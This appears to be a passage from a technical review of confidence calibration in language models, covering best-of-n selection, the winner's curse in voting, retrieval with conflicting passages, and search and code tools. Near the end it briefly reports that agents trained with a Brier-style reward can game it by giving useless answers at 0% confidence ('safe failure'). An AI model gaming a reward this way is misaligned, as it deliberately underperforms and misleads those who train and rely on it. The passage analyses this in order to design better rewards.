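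A score that is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones can still fail in best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compares the highest score among the right answers with the highest among the wrong ones. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, then as the number of answers grows, the highest score eventually comes from the group with the larger spread, even if its average is lower.

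For example, suppose half of the drafts are right. The right drafts' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong drafts' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows the chance that a draft with a given score is right.

| Score | Chance that the draft is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |

A higher score is a good sign only up to about 2. Fewer than three drafts in a thousand score above 4, so an operator who checks the scores on ordinary drafts will hardly ever see the problem, but a system that draws hundreds of drafts and returns the top one will run into it constantly. Yano and colleagues estimate the number of drafts, $n^{*}$, at which the wrong answers' top score catches up:

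$$\ln n^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' scores, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those of the wrong answers' scores. In the example, the right-hand side is 2, so $n^{*}$ is about seven drafts. They also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two normal distributions to the observed scores and takes the one with the higher mean to be the right answers, which would fail if the scoring rule preferred wrong answers on average.

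In practice, choosing the answer with the highest score can be more or less accurate than choosing by judges' verdicts. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, returning the highest-scoring answer was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it was about 43% accurate, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

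The scoring rule may also favour drafts that state high confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that this widens the gap between stated confidence and the model's true chance of success on the question when three conditions hold. First, the true chance is below the confidence that the system requires before it acts without approval. Second, some drafts state at least the required confidence, and among those drafts a higher stated confidence never brings a lower score. Third, no scores are tied. The average squared gap among selected drafts that meet the requirement is then at least as large as among unselected ones, and strictly larger for two or more drafts unless they all state the same confidence.

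If the true chance is 50%, the requirement is 70%, and drafts state confidence levels spread evenly between 70% and 90%, the average stated confidence is 80% for a single draft and about 88% for the most confident of eight. The gap between stated confidence and the true chance is sure to keep growing with the number of drafts $n$ only if the score rises strictly with stated confidence over its whole range. Without this condition, selection could even narrow the gap, for instance if the top-scoring drafts were a rare kind that stated modest confidence.

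The theorem compares stated confidence with the success rate on the question, so it concerns capability calibration. If the more confident drafts are right more often, a user may have good reason to trust the selected draft more than the question's success rate suggests. Lovén and colleagues also used a selection rule that compared each draft's confidence with its actual correctness and gave no bonus for high confidence. Choosing among 32 drafts this way halved the Brier score, but it required the right answers, which a deployed system doesn't have.

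### The winner's curse in majority voting

The obvious confidence figure for a system that uses majority voting is the winning answer's share of the votes. This share is too high on average, even as an estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

Suppose a model gives two answers to a question equally often, and the system draws ten samples. The votes split evenly 25% of the time. Otherwise one answer gets at least six votes, and the system reports at least 60% confidence. The winner's expected share is about 62%, although each answer's true share is 50%. The excess is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ votes, so it falls to six percentage points at 50 votes and four at 100. This is the winner's curse, the upward bias in an option's score when the option is chosen because it scored highest.

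Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, study two ways of turning votes into confidence. Their framework, Sem-ECE, samples many answers, uses a language model to group them by meaning, and computes ECE from the size of the groups. The same-sample estimator takes the winner's share of the votes that chose it. The held-out estimator chooses the winner with one block of samples, $N$, and measures its share in a separate block, $E$:

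$$\hat{c}_1 = \max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k), \qquad \hat{c}_2 = \hat{\pi}_E(\hat{z}_N).$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_N(k)$ is answer $k$'s share of the first block, $\hat{z}_N$ is the winner there, and $\hat{\pi}_E$ gives shares of the second block.

As estimates of how often the model gives its most probable answer, the same-sample figure is too high on average and the held-out figure is too low. Suppose the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, with ten votes in each block and ties broken at random. The same-sample figure averages 65%. The held-out figure averages 55%, because B wins the first block 27% of the time, and the second block then measures B's share, which averages 40%.

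Wang and colleagues call this second error a downward bias, but 55% is the better figure for a user. If A is right on 60% of such questions and B on the rest, the system's answers are right 55% of the time, because it sometimes returns B. The held-out estimator is too low only for a system that always identifies the favourite. Individual held-out figures are still noisy, since ten fresh votes can also split eight to two by luck. Splitting the samples leaves fewer for choosing the answer.

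They prove that both biases shrink to zero as the number of samples $n$ grows, very quickly if one answer is far ahead and in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the top two are close. When the model is overconfident on close questions, the held-out estimator has the lower ECE on them. The difference between the two figures can also flag close questions without an answer key.

The experiments used 50 answers per question from five commercial models on three question sets. The same-sample figure uses all 50 answers, and the held-out figure is an average over ten random splits into halves of 25. The table shows the results on SimpleQA.

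| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, same-sample | ECE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

The held-out estimator had a lower ECE than the same-sample estimator in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and the lowest ECE of the three methods in 12 of them. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE in the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to stated confidence because a response without a readable figure counted as 100% confidence.

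Holding out samples reduced the error by only 0.006 to 0.020, leaving an error of 0.17 to 0.67. At 50 samples, the winner's curse therefore explains little of the miscalibration, which came mostly from models repeating wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean agreement of 83.5% on SimpleQA but was right 48.2% of the time, and no way of counting votes can fix that gap. The curse matters more for a system that draws only a few samples. With five votes and two equally likely answers, the winner's expected share is 69%.

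### When voting makes answers worse

Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. If the right answer has a 60% share and a single wrong answer has the rest, ten votes raise accuracy from 60% to 73%, and a very large number would raise it to nearly 100%. The winner's vote share would then settle at 60%, which is far too low as a confidence estimate. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this underconfidence on grade-school math. If the wrong answer has the 60% share instead, the vote counts look the same, with the winner's share of ten votes still averaging 65%, but accuracy falls from 40% to 27%.

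Bahuguna measured how often the second case occurs on GPQA. A majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions outweighed the losses. An operator who looked only at the averages would miss that voting lowered accuracy on most questions.

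High agreement didn't identify the questions on which voting helped. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama was right more often in its low-agreement group. Bahuguna also tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples and left accuracy almost unchanged, so it saved computation but didn't avoid the harmful votes.

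Both models are small, and Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing among four options. A stronger model would presumably favor the right answer on many more of these questions. But the five models on SimpleQA also agreed strongly on wrong answers whenever the questions were hard enough, so the problem doesn't go away with size.

### When selection leaves calibration intact

The winner's curse applies beyond votes to any decision that picks the option with the highest estimated value. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this general form in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average and has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect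 to be disappointed by that amount. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the simulation results because of an error, but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

Each estimate in the example is unbiased, which means that for a given true value, the estimates average out to that value. Calibration requires the reverse, that for a given estimate, the true values average out to the estimate. A vote share is unbiased but not calibrated, because an answer with eight votes out of ten is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky.

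The Bayesian remedy is to replace each estimate with the expected true value given the data and a prior, which describes how true values are distributed before anyone sees the votes. If there are two possible answers and every true share from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, eight votes out of ten give an expected share of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%. If the prior is right, the system can report this figure for the winner without correcting further for selection. With a prior that fixed each answer's true share at 50%, the same eight votes would give 50%.

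The same idea shows when selection does no harm. Let $I$ be everything the selector sees, including all the drafts and all their scores, and let each score be the true probability given that information:

$$q_i = \Pr(\text{draft } i \text{ is right} \mid I).$$

The selector's choice $w$ depends only on $I$, apart from any random tie-breaking. Learning that draft $w$ won therefore adds no information to $I$, and the draft's chance of being right is still $q_w$. Among cases where the winning score is 80%, 80% of the returned answers are right. This holds whether the system takes the highest score, stops at the first score above a threshold or picks at random.

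Calibrating each score on its own is not enough. Suppose a system has two drafts that give the same answer, which is right half of the time, and it scores each draft separately as either 80% or 20%. Each score independently has an 80% chance of being high if the answer is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Taken alone, each score is perfectly calibrated.

| The two scores | How often this happens | How often the answer is right |
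|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 6% |

Even if each draft's score is calibrated on its own, a system that reports the higher of two scores might say 80% when its answer is right only 73% of the time. With eight drafts, that could fall to 55%. Reporting only the highest score leaves out the evidence in the lower ones. The highest score would still be calibrated if each draft's score and correctness were independent of every other draft's, but drafts answering the same question share its difficulty and often make the same mistake.

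*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the error when a program tries $K$ changes to a model and keeps the one with the best measured result. With normally distributed results and fresh test data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. For eight candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.42. If their results have a standard deviation of ten points and half of the variance is real, the winner measures 14 points above the average but is only seven points better. In Smith and Winkler's example, none of the variance is real and $\kappa_3$ is 0.85, so the formula gives their result.

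The same bias can affect a single candidate if the system keeps it only when it scores well. If a change makes a model worse, and the standard deviation of the measurement noise equals the true decline, the system will sometimes measure an improvement and accept the change. In those cases, the measured result is too high by about 1.5 times the true decline on average.

An operator may prefer a range to a corrected figure. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a confidence interval for the winner's true value that remains valid after selection, even when the candidates' errors depend on one another. The interval is wide when several candidates are close and approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead. Splitting the data, as the held-out estimator does, is simpler but can lead to a worse winner because it leaves less data for making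 the choice.

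## Does retrieved text make confidence more or less reliable?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved passages to a model's prompt, which gives the model new information, unlike choosing among drafts. The passages can change how often the model is right, how confident it is, or both. Calibration improves only if the model's confidence moves closer to its accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 20% of questions right from memory and 95% right when the prompt contains a passage with the answer. It reports 90% confidence whenever it has passages of any kind. If the search finds the right passage for a share $r$ of the questions, and useless passages do no harm, then

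$$\text{accuracy at "90%"} = 0.20 + 0.75\,r.$$

The 90% confidence is accurate if the search succeeds about 93% of the time. If it succeeds half the time, the answers are right 57.5% of the time. An operator who switches to a worse search index can therefore make the system overconfident without changing the model. To stay calibrated, the model would have to detect when the passages don't help and lower its confidence.

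### The same models with and without retrieval

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured stated confidence in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them ordinary assistants and two of them reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches), Bamboogle (questions that combine two facts) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning). The models received three Wikipedia passages from one of two search programs, either BM25, which matches keywords, or Contriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning. When the models reasoned step by step, average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58 for every combination of model and search program.

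That is very poor calibration, but the same models were even worse calibrated without passages, so retrieval didn't cause it. The table gives average ECE over the four question sets, measured with a simpler prompt that didn't ask for reasoning.

| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
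| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the passages help a model recall what it knows and recognize what it doesn't. A simpler explanation is that the models were already very confident and retrieval made more of their answers right. Both may be partly right, since average AUROC also rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64 with BM25 and 0.63 with Contriever. The exception was StrategyQA, where ECE was slightly higher with retrieval in seven of eight comparisons, perhaps because guessing already gets half of yes-or-no questions right.

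Accuracy can also rise without a matching change in confidence. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured uncertainty as the number of options they had to keep for the right answer to be among them about 90% of the time. On claims made in conversations, basic retrieval raised accuracy from 47% to 72% and cut the average number of options from 2.55 to 2.05. On health claims, it raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but that average hardly changed (2.62 and 2.65).

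### Adding bad passages to a good one

Liu and colleagues tested which kinds of passages make confidence less reliable by starting with one passage that contained the right answer and adding two written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were irrelevant, related to the question but without the answer, or contradictory (supporting a wrong answer). The ECE and AUROC figures below are averages over the four question sets and three positions of the correct passage in the prompt. The last column compares mean confidence on Natural Questions and Bamboogle with that in the first row.

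| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 | – |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 | higher |
| Plus two related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 | higher |
| Plus two contradictory | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | about the same |

These small models were fairly well calibrated when given only a correct passage. Irrelevant and related passages made calibration modestly worse. Contradictory passages raised ECE about fivefold and left confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Llama was somewhat better calibrated when the correct passage came last (ECE 0.45) than first (0.53).

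On StrategyQA, Llama's AUROC with contradictory passages was about 0.33, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so both false passages supported it and outnumbered the true one. When Llama saw only contradictory passages, its average ECE over the four sets reached 0.78. A careful human reader might also be fooled if every source agreed on the same falsehood, but would have a clear reason for doubt if three sources disagreed.

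### Why confidence stays high

If a model cannot determine which of three conflicting passages is true and picks one at random, it will be right a third of the time and should report about 33% confidence. Instead, the models seem to pick one answer and report the confidence they would have had if no other passage had contradicted it.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Its experiments replaced a model's wrong answers with the right ones and with other substitutes. The results indicate that certain internal components produce the stated confidence from the answer the model has committed to, and respond little to whether that answer is true. Nobody has directly tested whether this applies when a model reads retrieved passages, but if the same components are at work there, a conflict could change which answer the model picks while barely changing its stated confidence.

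Irrelevant text may also raise a model's confidence, even though it contains no evidence for any answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) isolates part of this effect by having a model rate the same partial solutions with and without extra context in the prompt. On average, the model rated them as more likely to be right when the extra context was present. The difference matched changes in how often the model checked its own work, so distraction may raise confidence by reducing self-checking.

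Confidence signals that don't rely on the model's own statement can rise too. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven measures based on token probabilities or on differences among ten sampled answers. One roughly counts the different meanings among the samples. For Mistral-7B on questions about lesser-known people and things, that count fell from 4.18 without a document to 1.08 with an irrelevant one, the same value as with a document containing the answer. The samples would also agree if the model kept replying that the document didn't help, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that the model was confident in a particular wrong answer.

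The drop in uncertainty seems to come mostly from questions where the document changes the answer. When an irrelevant document left Llama 2's answer unchanged, most of the measures stayed about the same or showed slightly more uncertainty.

Nguyen and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect. When they added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones, both accuracy and certainty fell on two of three datasets. But they measured certainty by how many answer options they had to include for the right answer to be among them often enough. That number has to grow when a model becomes less accurate, even if the model stays just as confident, so its confidence may not have fallen.

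### One supporting passage among ten

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the number of helpful and unhelpful passages. The unhelpful ones resembled the question but didn't support the right answer. They tested a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones, both with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives Brier scores, excluding refusals, for agreement among 16 samples and for a single stated percentage.

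| Passages in the prompt | English: agreement | English: stated | Chinese: agreement | Chinese: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 supporting, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 5 supporting, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 1 supporting, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

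A single supporting passage greatly improved agreement confidence, and adding ten unhelpful passages made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as extremely well calibrated in this case. A model that is nearly always right gets a good Brier score by always being confident, so some of the improvement comes from easier questions, but not all of it. With one supporting passage among ten, Qwen2.5-7B was right 86% of the time. Reporting 86% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.118, while its agreement confidence scored about 0.08.

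They also conclude that calibration gets worse when every passage is unhelpful. In the table, that holds for agreement, though only barely in Chinese. It doesn't hold for stated confidence, whose Brier score improved in both languages with all four prompts used to ask for it. The scores also leave out an important change in behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B refused 3% of the questions without passages and 36% with ten unhelpful ones, including more than a third of those it could have answered from memory. The answers it did give were right only 17% of the time, down from 41%.

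The two studies suggest that the number of bad passages matters much less than their content. Calibration suffered little when nineteen of twenty passages failed to answer the question and the other one did, but two passages supporting a wrong answer were enough to ruin it. Before trimming the list of results, an operator who wants reliable confidence should therefore probably check whether the search finds the answer and whether the sources conflict.

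Neither study fully explains the ECE above 0.4 with real search results. Failure to retrieve the right passage doesn't seem to be enough, because Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.27 when it saw only irrelevant passages written by Gemini and 0.26 when it saw only related ones, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 with real passages. Real search results may contain more convincing near misses, such as an article about a different person with the same name, which would act more like contradictions than like noise. Or the artificial passages may have been too easy to dismiss.

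### Do larger models handle conflict better?

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which may be much worse than current commercial ones at spotting a dubious passage. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-4o, which is larger but dates from 2024. The table shows GPT-4o's stated confidence on 200 science questions.

| Text supplied with the question | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
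|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 0.195 |
| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% | 0.073 |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% | 0.171 |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% | 0.200 |
| Correct, plus half as many false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 0.072 |

GPT-4o became less confident when it saw only irrelevant or false text, and it handled mixed text almost as well as correct text alone. These results look much better than the small models', but GPT-4o's mixed text had two true sentences for every false one, whereas Liu and colleagues' test had two false passages and one true one. A model that followed the majority would therefore do well in the GPT-4o test and badly in Liu and colleagues'. The GPT-4o test also replaced the correct text with irrelevant text instead of presenting them together, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would become overconfident when irrelevant passages surround a good one.

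*Sufficient Context* (2024) reports a different problem with refusals in larger models. Gemini, GPT and Claude models refused less often with retrieval, and often answered wrongly when the passages didn't contain enough information. According to Kale's *Look It Up* (2025), the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more accurate but worse calibrated with access to web search, though they chose when to search. Testing current commercial models on a fixed set of conflicting passages would answer the question better than any of these comparisons.

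### Training a model to judge its sources

Liu and colleagues also trained their four models to ignore irrelevant passages, and to answer from memory when the passages contradict each other or none of them helps.

Each model answered HotpotQA questions with various mixtures of passages, labelling every passage before giving an answer and a confidence. From 96,000 responses per model, the researchers kept 1,945 in which the labels were right and the model had applied the rules. When several responses to a question qualified, they chose the one whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. This is an odd target for calibration, because if a model gets a question right only once in 16 attempts, the procedure can still select that one answer at 100% confidence.

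The method still worked. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the four models with no special instructions, with the rules in the prompt, and after training.

| Passages | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, artificial mixtures | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Five, artificial mixtures | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Real results from BM25 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
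| Real results from Contriever | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Roughly half of the gain came from the rules in the prompt, which an operator can also use with a closed model. Training only on the answers and confidence figures, without the reasoning about passages, gave no improvement on the three-passage mixtures. Three of the models became 1 to 2 points more accurate on those mixtures, but Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration improved most there, lost about 5 points of accuracy. An ECE of 0.30 is still too high for a user to rely on the confidence figure.

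The rule about contradictions is the weakest part of the method. Operators add retrieval because a model's memory is incomplete and out of date, but under this rule the model falls back on that memory when the sources conflict, which is when they most need weighing. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model is asked which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. One passage correctly gives Rigel VII, and two give invented alternatives. The untrained model chose one of the false answers with 80% confidence. The trained model answered "Xenon Prime", which appears in none of the passages, with 10% confidence. That is much better calibrated, but picking a passage at random would have given a one-in-three chance of being right.

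They defend the rule as a cautious fallback for calibration, not the best way to find the truth, and point out that average accuracy mostly held up. But that average also covers questions without any conflict, so it can't show what the rule costs where it applies. A model could instead keep the best-supported answer and lower its confidence. Suppose an official page is right 90% of the time and a forum post 60%, with independent errors, and exactly one of them is right about a given question. The chance that it is the official page is

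$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 86\%.$$

A model that ignored both and answered from memory might be perfectly calibrated at 20%, and much less useful.

Soudani and colleagues instead leave the answer unchanged and multiply the system's uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on how well the document supports the answer, as judged by a separate fact-checking model. With their fitted weights, the factor runs from 0.2, when the document fully supports an answer that retrieval hasn't changed, to 1.2, when there is no support and the answer has changed. For Llama 2 7B, applying the factor to the measure that counts different meanings raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74 on Natural Questions and from 0.62 to 0.72 on the questions about lesser-known people and things. The method assumes that the documents are true and don't contradict each other, so a false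 passage would make the system more confident in the wrong answer taken from it.

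## How do search and code tools change confidence?

In most of the retrieval experiments, the researchers chose which passages a model received. Many deployed models now determine whether to search the web or run a program, what to look for and when to stop. For these models, search often brings confidence closer to accuracy when right answers are counted as well as wrong ones, mainly because it makes more answers right. The best-known claim, that search makes such models overconfident and code makes them less so, is based on a small model and a measure that ignores right answers.

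### Search and code in one small model

The claim comes from *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes evidence tools from verification tools. Evidence tools, such as web search and document retrieval, fetch outside information that may be wrong or irrelevant. Verification tools, such as code interpreters and calculators, execute an instruction and return a deterministic result.

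The study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three settings. The model answered from memory, used a tool when prompted to, or used a tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to. The tool was search for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. The confidence columns below show the model's mean stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

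| Test (tool) | Accuracy: direct | Prompted | Trained | Confidence when wrong: direct | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
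| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code on every test, and the differences between the direct and trained settings were statistically significant. Some of the rise with search may come from the training, since rewarding only right answers raises confidence. But prompting alone also raised confidence in wrong answers, by two points on one test and five on the other.

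### What confidence on wrong answers leaves out

Comparing the same questions in all three settings keeps their difficulty fixed, but it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time without search and states 20% confidence in every answer. With search, it is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated in both settings, yet its confidence rises from 20% to 90% on the questions it gets wrong in both.

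The table contains enough information to estimate the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $w$ the mean confidence in wrong answers and $r$ the mean confidence in right ones. The gap is

$$a r + (1-a) w - a.$$

If the model is at least as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, $r$ lies between $w$ and 1, so the gap lies between $w - a$ and $(1-a)w$. The ranges below also assume that the model was about as confident in its other wrong answers as in the shared ones. The last column gives the ECE that Xuan and colleagues report for agents that were trained in the same way and had the same accuracies on the search tests.

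| Test (tool) | Estimated gap: direct | Prompted | Trained | Reported ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.528 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.67–0.70 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.699 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.692 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.81–0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.687 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.43–0.47 | 0.12–0.20 | 0.151 |

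All five reported errors fall inside the estimated ranges, so the assumptions seem reasonable. On Natural Questions, search reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 20 points, because accuracy rose much more. On HotpotQA, the two rose by similar amounts, so the gap hardly changed. Neither result fits the conclusion that search made calibration markedly worse.

The result for code holds only after training. When the model was only prompted to use the interpreter, the gap widened on all three math tests. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 15 points, but confidence in wrong answers fell by only 6.

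The rise in confidence on wrong answers still matters for some uses. A company that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human reviewer would catch fewer of these errors after adding search, even though the system would make fewer errors in total.

### Noisy evidence and error messages

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each kind of tool gives. A search engine nearly always returns something, and the results rarely indicate that the model's answer is wrong. They often share words with the question, which a model can mistake for support, and the act of searching may itself raise the model's confidence. A program, by contrast, can crash and produce an error message, which is evidence that something has gone wrong.

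A calibrated model would change its confidence much more after running a program than after finding plausible passages in a search. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and programs run without an error for 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A clean run should raise the confidence to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, and a crash should lower it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. If searches find plausible passages for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, finding such passages should raise the confidence only to 51%.

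The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The subject changed along with the tool, from factual questions to math. The model's confidence in wrong math answers also started at 97%, which left almost no room for it to rise. Hiding the interpreter's error messages, or adding a warning to useless search results, would test the explanation more directly.

The two kinds of tool also overlap, so how a model uses a tool may matter more than which kind it is. Xuan and colleagues count database queries as verification, but a query for the wrong year still returns a number. A search can also verify, if the model looks up its proposed answer and finds a page that contradicts it.

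Deterministic output can still mislead a model if the program solves the wrong problem. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that models using a code interpreter for math often trust results they should doubt or ignore results they should use. Their confidence in the code was markedly lower when the reasoning behind it was incomplete or flawed, but the models mostly fail to use this signal unaided. When confidence in the code falls below a threshold, the paper's method prompts the model to reconsider its reasoning before relying on the output.

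Signals from inside the model can also miss tool failures. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tested six open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools. Confidence derived from the entropy of the models' outputs had an average ECE of 0.79, far higher than on tests of pure reasoning. The paper's causal analysis identified success in the first round of tool calls as a direct cause of right answers, and entropy alone doesn't capture that success. GAIA tasks also differ from the reasoning tests in other ways, so the higher error can't be attributed to tools alone.

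### Training agents to state their confidence

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with rewards for calibration. They used three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, a program that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each agent had to finish with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

The first reward extends the single-turn calibration reward of Damani and colleagues by giving the squared error a weight $\lambda$:

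$$R = y - \lambda(q-y)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ the outcome, as before. With $\lambda = 1$, the original version, a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0 if the agent states 0% confidence.

An agent can exploit this by giving a useless answer and stating 0%, which Xuan and colleagues call safe failure. It isn't the best possible strategy, since an agent with a chance $p$ of being right can earn $p^2$ by stating $p$. But agents start out overconfident. If an agent has a 30% chance of being right and states 90%, its expected reward is

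$$0.30 - (0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.7 \times 0.81) = -0.27.$$

Giving up earns 0, so training may teach the agent to give up before it learns to attempt the task and state 30% confidence, which would earn 0.09. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the same overconfident attempt earns 0.11, more than giving up.

The second formula, the margin-separated reward, has different terms for right and wrong answers:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

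A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so failing on purpose never beats a right answer. But the formula rewards honest confidence only if the two weights are equal. The confidence that maximizes the expected reward is

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)},$$

so if $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, the agent does best to state 33% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

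If both weights equal $\beta$, the formula equals $1 + \beta$ times the weighted Brier reward with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. For example, $\beta = 1/2$ gives the same incentives as $\lambda = 1/3$. Xuan and colleagues conclude that strict separation of the rewards is essential, but the weighted Brier reward with $\lambda = 1/3$ also separates them, since a right answer earns at least 2/3. The important choice seems to be how heavily to weight correctness against calibration.

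The table compares ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, with the plain Brier reward ($\lambda = 1$) and the margin-separated reward. None of the agents had trained on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions.

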